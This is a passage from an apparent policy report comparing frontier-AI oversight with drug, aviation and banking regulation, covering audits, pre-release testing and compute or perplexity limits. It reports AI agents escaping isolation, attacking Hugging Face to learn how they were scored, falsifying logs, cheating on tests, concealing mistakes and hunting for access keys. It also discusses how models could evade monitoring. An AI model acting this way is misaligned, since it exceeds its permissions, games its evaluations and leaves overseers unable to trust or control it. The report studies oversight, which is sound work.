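| New York (2027) | Safety framework, incident reports | State officials | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois (2027) | Safety framework, risk assessments, incident reports | State officials; independent auditor from 2028 | Fines, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |
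| European Union | Technical documents, risk assessments, incident reports | European Commission and experts it appoints | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| US federal framework | Early access to a model, if the developer agrees | Federal officials | None for declining to take part |

### Federal testing before release

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before their release to other trusted partners. According to an article on Mondaq, the administration had earlier considered 90 days, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. The article also suggests that companies may find it hard to refuse because refusing could attract national-security scrutiny. Federal criminal law forbids knowingly lying to officials about material facts, but developers that stay out of the programme don't have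 to answer questions under it.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House completed the detailed framework by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House does not plan to publish it. People briefed on the contents told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a given model should have gone through the review or whether it did.

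The US government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let CAISI test models for national-security risks before release, including in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

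Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has also tested models by agreement with developers. In 2025 OpenAI said it had given the institute versions of its models with some safeguards removed, as well as the internal reasoning of its safety monitors. This access lets testers look for weaknesses that an ordinary user would struggle to find.

These bodies produce their own data, so they depend less on the developer's results. But a test before release can miss dangers that arise earlier. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it. At the White House's August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible.

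### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

After the break-in, OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study how its agents had behaved. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They questioned nine of its researchers and obtained about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

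METR checked whether the records were complete. OpenAI had first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR noted the gaps in this selection, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then took 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its records were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. It had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nobody at the company had redacted the records, though it saw no sign of redaction.

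METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seemed aimed more at learning how OpenAI was scoring the agents' test than at stealing the answers. It was much larger than people had believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

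It is harder to say how much OpenAI would have disclosed without METR. The company published its own report the same day, drawing partly on METR's findings. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also expanded its account in July to include more affected organisations. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI still had not disclosed some matters after both reports appeared.

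OpenAI also limited what METR could examine. It chose the dates the review covered, which excluded earlier misbehaviour during training and a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how far the security breach extended or whether the planned fixes would work. METR could not run the main model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained. However, METR could say whether a removal mattered, and it said it had marked any important to its conclusions.

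The evidence was hard to trust. The records were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The model made mistakes, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records, apparently as experiments. METR found no larger falsification but could not rule it out. Investigators of the 737 MAX had no comparable reason to doubt their flight recorder data.

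Records of an agent's reasoning may also become less useful to investigators, even if their access stays the same. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests of a newer model, Astra, the model's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

### The wiki incident and OpenAI's reporting plan

In September 2026 outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective made public another incident involving OpenAI's agents, after finding about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

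OpenAI said it had considered the incident similar to others it had already described. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Both statements may be true, but they show how a developer can leave the public with an incomplete picture without saying anything false. Readers can learn from one example what kind of thing went wrong, but not how often it happened.

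Later that month OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six more incidents. In these incidents, models had concealed mistakes, searched for leaked access keys and uploaded files to public websites without permission, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

Under the framework, any employee can flag an incident for review by OpenAI's safety teams. The company promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases will take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay any case. Employees who think the company is wrong to withhold a case can appeal to senior managers, but the decision is still OpenAI's. The company faces no penalty for missing its deadlines.

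### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office announced the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit uses the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. No court has ruled on the allegations.

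The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, OpenAI could not have reported the attack sooner, however honest it was.

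The complaint also states that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI described six incidents in September, but the two figures may not be comparable, because it had published other incidents elsewhere and some of the 80 may have been minor.

The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is true, a state official with legal power to demand records received less than METR did by invitation. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to be more guarded with a prosecutor than with researchers. This is a serious problem for a regulator that has to both investigate a company and oppose it in court.

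The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is also investigating. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations, according to CBS News. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The inquiry may give officials records that the voluntary framework does not require developers to provide, though it does not show that either company broke the law.

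### Who counts as independent

The credibility of METR's findings depends on its independence from the companies it studies. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. Critics also object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted work on the risks of AI. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR responded that he joined after the investigation ended.

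METR has said it takes no money from frontier developers. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it gave METR free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. METR used the models to analyse the records, so the free use covered an expense of the investigation more than it compensated METR.

METR also depends on developers for access, since it cannot investigate a company that refuses to let it in. It acknowledged that it needs good relations with developers, and that worries about discouraging them from inviting outsiders had affected its judgement during drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions. Even if it refuses developers' money, METR could lose access by displeasing them, much as Gujarat's old auditors could lose a fee by displeasing a plant.

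AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked for developers are well placed to test models. The careers of people who worked on one report about California's law illustrate how small the field is. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) called for stronger outside evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents. By the time it appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another writer to the state office that receives developers' reports.

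The White House favours letting the industry find ways to police itself. An official told Curi that the leading companies have the most expertise and should agree among themselves on what they want. But if METR's ties to developers make it unsuitable, the developers themselves are even less suitable. Commercial firms such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems, but for clients whose business they want to keep. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Rivals would have a strong incentive to find faults, which is also why few companies would give them access.

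### Closest to the banks

American oversight of frontier AI resembles banks' use of internal models more than it resembles the arrangements in aviation or pharmaceuticals, because the company chooses how to measure its own risk. It is weaker than the banking arrangement, however. Supervisors approve banks' models, but no American official has to approve a developer's safety framework, and a worrying result does not automatically trigger any government requirement.

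The federal framework is particularly close to the SEC's programme for investment banks, which was also voluntary. AI is more like aviation in its shortage of independent experts. But the FAA can refuse a type certificate when it does not understand a system, if it knows the system exists.

Oversight of AI is furthest from drug regulation, where the FDA sees the trial plan in advance and patient-level data before it decides. METR saw agents' records in comparable detail, but only for one incident, and OpenAI granted access after the harm had occurred.

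In one respect, though, AI is easier to check than a drug. A government tester with access to a model can run its own tests and compare the results with the developer's, whereas the FDA cannot rerun a trial. The European Commission can now require developers to provide that access, but CAISI has to request it.

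## Whether checks on test data would transfer to frontier AI

Regulators and researchers in other industries have used four main checks on company data: tests specified in advance, the regulator's own analysis of the raw data, on-site inspections, and auditors whom the company neither chooses nor pays. Some could work better for AI than for drugs, but others depend on conditions that AI does not yet meet.

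### Tests fixed in advance

Specifying a drug trial's main outcome in advance works because the FDA has the plan before any results exist, learns of every later-stage trial, and usually knows what to measure, such as deaths or heart attacks.

AI developers could easily file a test plan in advance too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends naming the questions, measures and success criteria before anyone sees a result. It is harder to make sure that the developer hasn't already run the test. A drug trial takes months or years and involves many patients and doctors, so a sponsor can hardly run one in secret. A developer can run an AI test overnight, look at the score and then file a plan for the version of the test it liked, so the plan proves little without a log of every earlier run.

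Part of the plan also has to stay secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them. But secrecy may not always help. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI companies compete on test scores. Withholding the questions and their weights brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most tests but moved them further away on a few. The researchers meant the simulation to suggest hypotheses, not to predict what real companies would do.

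### No agreed measure of danger

Fixing a test plan in advance does not help if the tests measure the wrong outcome. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, an American company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance in 1937, then sold it. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Registering those tests beforehand would not have prevented the deaths, because none of them tested for toxicity.

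AI has no equivalent of a count of deaths. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* that test scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. A small rise in a score might reflect a large gain in ability or almost none.

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known attempt at a more meaningful scale. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's original results showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that abilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly but getting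 harder to measure.

METR's estimates of models' time horizons have become less precise as the models have improved. Earlier in 2026, METR put the time horizon of a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated during testing.

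METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but a computer can't check the answers to some of them. In one, models designed new AI tests and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reported that the staff found none of them useful. A regulator would struggle to verify such a score because it depends on the scorers' opinions.

All this is a good reason not to tie a legal requirement to a general score. But the FDA regulates drugs without a general scale of health, and an AI regulator could likewise ask whether a model can do one specified harmful thing, such as break into a computer network without help. This works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. For example, a plan for the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July 2026 probably would not have listed an attack on Hugging Face among its outcomes.

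### Analysing the raw data

The FDA's re-analysis depends on detailed patient records and on statisticians who can redo the sponsor's work. AI tests produce records at least as detailed, since a computer can save every command a model gives and every reply it receives.

Outsiders have already learned a good deal by re-analysing METR's results. Using data on 26 AI models, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

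ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, looked at errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data, which a regulator with the right legal powers could demand.

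Even complete records of a test leave some questions open. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist from METR, and its answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Such answers provide little evidence unless a tester can verify some of them.

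A regulator could also receive more data than it can review. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argued that giving an auditor a million documents is no more useful than giving them none, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people. Random sampling would also help, as long as the regulator draws the sample.

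### One hacking test, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model cannot reliably break into a company's network without human help. With a fixed plan and access to raw data, the test might go like this:

1. The regulator and the developer agree on what to measure and where to draw the line. The model will attack 20 simulated networks. If it gets into five or more, the developer must add safeguards before release.
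2. They fix the conditions, including the version of the model, its tools, its time limit and whether its usual safeguards are switched off. They also fix the number of attempts. A model that gets into a network on 10 per cent of its attempts has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting in at least once in ten. Real attackers can try again, so the plan allows ten attempts at each network.
3. The developer files the plan with the regulator. An outside tester builds the networks and keeps them from the developer, so that nobody can train the model on them.
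4. The tester runs the test and logs every run, including any that it abandons. Suppose the model can get into 30 per cent of such networks. It should manage six of the 20 on average, but it has a 24 per cent chance of managing four or fewer and so passing by luck. If the developer could take the test three times with fresh networks and report only the best result, the chance of a pass would rise to 56 per cent.
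5. The regulator receives the full record of each attempt, with the instructions, commands, replies, settings and computing time. Its analysts recount the successes and examine the failures. If the model got into four networks and a crashed tool spoiled its attempts on two others, the tester repeats those two. One more success would cross the line.
6. Before release, the regulator confirms that the model going on sale is the one the tester examined. It also records which later changes would make the result invalid.

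The log in step 4 is the weakest point, because the developer could have practised on similar networks beforehand without recording it. A model may also behave differently when it appears to be under test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research non-profit Transluce, told Krywko that researchers do not yet know how to solve this problem.

### Inspectors inside the company

FDA inspectors can catch invented data because hospitals keep medical records that the sponsor did not write. An AI developer owns all the original records of its tests, so inspectors have to choose their own samples and question staff. METR did both during its six days at OpenAI, but by invitation and within limits that OpenAI set.

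In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access similar to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the proposal was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Experience in banking partly supports Edwards's fear. Brundage and colleagues cite the supervisors who work inside large banks as a precedent, but staff of the New York Fed described examiners there as deferring to the banks they supervised. Rotating evaluators and adding surprise visits by outsiders would reduce the risk. Both measures would also take time, because each newcomer has to learn how the company works.

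Secrecy is a further difficulty. Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the evaluators' reports, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Edwards expects commercial and political interests to influence what it removes. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Newsroom America described it as heavily redacted. Redactions do less harm if a regulator can read the full report and an arbitrator can settle disputes about what to publish, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

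### Auditors the company neither chooses nor pays

The reform in Gujarat assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and checked their work with surprise re-measurements. Re-measurement should be easier for AI than for most products, because a second team can repeat a test on the same version of a model.

Random assignment requires several auditors who can do the same work, and AI has few. If only one organisation can run a particular biological test, the auditor for that test cannot be chosen at random. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, had 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

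The shortage of auditors is worse if Chiodo is right that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics and letting people who recently left AI companies do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the audited company. These measures would increase the number of auditors, but it would take time.

How auditors are paid could change sooner, because a common pool works even with only one auditor to pay. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, by regulators or through an industry levy. They recommend none of these yet because the evidence is thin, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Auditors paid from a pool would also need a legal right of access, so that they don't depend on the company's goodwill.

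### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of this work, supervised by a body like the one that oversees auditors of American listed companies. It would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the writers work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain from such a system. They grade audits by how much confidence each would justify:

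| Level | Access and length | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of one system and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; some access to the model's workings, internal documents and staff | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Hidden models and training runs | $1 million or more |
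| 3. High | Years; full access to all models and company activities | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; adds hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

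In the hacking example, a limited audit would run the test but take the developer's word about earlier runs. A moderate audit would also repeat some of the developer's own tests and confirm that the released model was the one tested. A high-assurance audit would check the developer's computing records for unreported runs. A very high-assurance audit would check those records against evidence from the hardware, in case the developer had falsified them.

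Brundage and colleagues recommend limited audits for all frontier AI and moderate ones as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered limited audits already possible and expected moderate ones to be ready by mid-2026, given some investment. They thought high assurance might be feasible by early 2027 and very high assurance by late 2027, but only if major investment began soon.

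One obstacle to the top two levels is proving that nothing important is missing. An employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and a company could train another model without telling the auditor. Accounting for all of a company's computing would limit what it could hide, but is technically difficult. Auditors must also notice changes as they happen, since a company can switch off a safety filter in moments.

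The auditor may also need the records that a company has most reason to protect, including trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an outsider test a model while both sides keep their information private. So far the software has worked only on small systems that Anthropic does not sell.

Even a sound audit may go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding expire when the conditions behind it change. To avoid repeating the whole audit, they would examine a company's management once or twice a year, review new models as they appear and monitor settings automatically. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should require a new audit. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates, and if it is too high, a developer can change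 a model substantially through small steps that never trigger a new audit.

### Which tests governments should run

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives governments a larger role. It compares nine audit regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, company accounts, securities, radio devices, and cybersecurity in nuclear power, electricity grids and defence contracting. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

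Researchers rated each industry low, medium or high on features such as possible harm to third parties, the cost of checking claims and the sensitivity of the information. They then looked at who designed the audits, collected the evidence and judged it. Public bodies generally did more of this work where the risks were serious or uncertain, checking was costly, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market.

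From this they derived a three-step method in which a government asks how critical an audit is, then who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, and finally which kind of auditor fits both answers. For AI, they concluded that public bodies or their appointed specialists should test for critical risks when doing so requires access to a model's workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit management and most security, and run standard tests that need only ordinary use of the model.

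On a rating scale from 1 to 3, company accounts averaged 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Stein and colleagues put AI anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, so it could rank below aviation or above nuclear cybersecurity. Their case for government testing depends on accepting that AI belongs near the top of that range.

Their staffing estimate is also rough. They took the number of public staff in each regime and scaled it to an AI industry with annual sales of $25 billion. Scaling from aviation gave 600 to 900 people, from medical devices 100 to 200, and from nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. They concluded that a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds. By this method, if the industry's sales quadrupled, so would the staff it needed, even if the number of models to test had not grown.

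Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not measure audit effectiveness directly" and instead assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit its industry. In their comparison, aviation is among the regimes with the most public involvement, yet the Federal Aviation Administration certified the 737 MAX after delegating most of the work to Boeing. The comparison is better evidence of what governments tend to do than of what keeps people safe. Still, government testers can obtain security clearances, which makes them a sensible choice for tests whose results would help an attacker.

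### Approval before release

*Certified Safe* proposes that a developer should need a regulator's permission to release a powerful model, as drug companies and aircraft manufacturers do for their products. The scheme follows the FAA's type certificate most closely and would cover any model whose training used more than a set amount of computing.

The developer would need permission before training began, and would have to supply a timetable, a forecast of the model's abilities and proof of its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the developer would receive a document setting out how it could use the model and which safeguards it had to maintain.

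This would put the burden of proof on the developer, so it could no longer gain by saying nothing. Starting before training would also cover models that a company never intends to sell, like the prototype in the Hugging Face attack. But *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a developer might still use a model internally without permission, and that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements or reliable experiments to test them. A threshold based on computing power might include safe models. Without better tests, a regulator would have to refuse almost every model or approve models on weak evidence.

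The most obvious objection is that approval would be too slow. A type certificate typically takes three to five years. AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Approving a model need not take nearly as long as certifying an aircraft, because AI tests do not require patients or flying hours. But the regulator would need its staff and tests ready before a developer applied, and would have to decide which updates needed a new approval.

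### Licensed private regulators

Clark and Hadfield proposed a way to make regulation adapt faster. A government would set the outcomes that AI companies must achieve, then license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Every company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete for customers. Unlike an auditor, a private regulator would design detailed requirements as well as check compliance. The government would supervise the regulators and could act against those that failed to deliver the outcomes.

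Competition between regulators might attract money and expertise that a public agency lacks. It might also reward leniency, since companies would choose and pay their own regulators. Clark and Hadfield recognised the risk of collusion and cited credit-rating agencies before 2008 and the certification of the 737 MAX as warnings. They found more encouraging examples in private certification of medical devices and in Britain's approved regulators for lawyers.

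A market of private regulators relies on the government noticing when one of them is too lenient. Officials can do this for frequent, visible failures, such as drone crashes, by comparing the records of different regulators' customers. It is much harder for rare catastrophes, because the customers of a lax regulator and a strict one might both have clean records for years. Assigning regulators at random would remove their incentive to please customers, but it would also weaken the competition that is meant to make the system work.

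## Whether fixed limits, incident data and staff protections would transfer to frontier AI

Audits and inspections, when they work, make a company's data more accurate. Other safeguards protect the public even when the data are wrong. A leverage ratio limits a bank's borrowing whatever its risk model shows. Insurers' records can reveal an injury that a drug trial missed, and an engineer with legal protection can report a danger that managers left out of the company's submission to the regulator.

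### Limits on computing power

The closest equivalent to a leverage ratio for AI is a limit on the total computation used to train a model, measured in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. An inspector could estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. For example, 50,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would take 58 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

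California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵. Developers may exceed either threshold, but they then have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents.

Fixed limits can go out of date quickly. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had used less than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, although Anthropic does not have other developers'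 training figures.

If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would then no longer cover it. Bank capital requirements do not weaken in this way, because $3 of capital always absorbs $3 of losses.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals and so expects the change to affect it more than most of them, which makes its advice more credible. But a lower threshold would soon need lowering again. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only legislators can change them.

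McCandlish's disclosure also matters for international agreements. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that many proposed agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs fewer chips than people assumed, someone could train one on an unmonitored cluster. Another commenter replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more chips.

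### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting a measure of capability instead. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word fragment is, on average, the same as in a choice between two equally likely ones. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, and a lower figure means better predictions.

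In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and argued that developers should use perplexity in shared safety standards. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models, which is the logarithm of their perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when the models began solving open mathematical problems. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

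Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to emerge at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI better. One possible milestone is a method to succeed the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea eight days later. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it or what would happen to any that did not, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

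Perplexity has two advantages over a count of operations. It reflects better algorithms as well as more computing, and developers can measure it before anyone uses the model. However, there may be little time to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

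### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own losses, but argued that the measure has serious drawbacks as a limit. Perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

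OpenAI's history supports Kaplan on this point. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the prediction loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all the company's progress in that time came from post-training and from models that reason before answering.

凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game, because a developer could change its training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Improving a leverage ratio is more expensive, because the bank must find real capital or give up assets.

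Even honest figures are hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,500 fragments and the other's splits it into 2,000, the average losses per fragment are 0.80 and 0.60, and the second model seems much more advanced. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warned that this difference in splitting would make Anthropic's models look too close to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters would solve this, but each company also uses its own private code as the test text. A fair comparison would need a common text that no model had seen in training.

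A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, much as a leverage ratio encourages banks to hold riskier assets. The effect seems modest for banks but could be large for AI. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). On that estimate, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress, though Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Kaplan thinks more reinforcement learning could be dangerous in itself, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

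Kaplan proposes also tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Bank regulators similarly use a leverage ratio alongside risk-based rules. But Kaplan's additional measures would depend on capability tests and so would share their weaknesses.

A leverage ratio also makes a bank hold extra capital to pay for losses if its risk estimates are wrong. No limit on AI can provide such a reserve, so a perplexity limit that developers set too high would not cover any of the resulting losses.

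### The same test for every developer

The Basel Committee had banks assess identical portfolios, which exposed outliers. An AI regulator could give every developer the same model, perhaps one that anyone can download, and ask each to run its own hacking tests on it. If one developer reported a 5 per cent success rate and the others about 30 per cent, that developer's tests would probably understate the danger of its own models too.

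The Committee could compare 15 or more banks at a time, but the US government's testing centre has agreements with only five AI developers. If two of the five use the same weak method, the regulator cannot easily tell whether those two or the other three are wrong. All five may also overlook the same risk, as banks did with top-rated mortgage securities.

AI has an advantage here, though, because a regulator can find the right answer itself. Nobody knew the true risk of the banks' portfolios, but government testers could run the shared model thousands of times. If the model succeeded in 30 per cent of their attempts and a developer reported 10 successes in 100, the probability of getting a result that low by chance would be less than one in 100,000. This comparison works even with a single developer, but a developer may test the shared model more carefully than its own models.

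Developers can also test one another's released models. For example, Kaplan's capability scores for OpenAI's models came from Anthropic's internal index. For work that outsiders cannot see, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If every developer used the same definitions, a regulator could ask why one company's figures differed from the rest.

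### Incident records that developers do not control

An AI counterpart to Sentinel, the FDA's system for querying insurers' records, could query the records of cloud companies that host AI agents, businesses that use them, and security agencies that investigate attacks. It might measure how many times per million tasks agents built on one model tried to use passwords nobody had given them, and compare that rate with those of other models.

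Outsiders already discover incidents that developers have missed or withheld, such as the Hugging Face attack and the agents' posts on the German wiki. But each incident became known only because someone happened to notice it.

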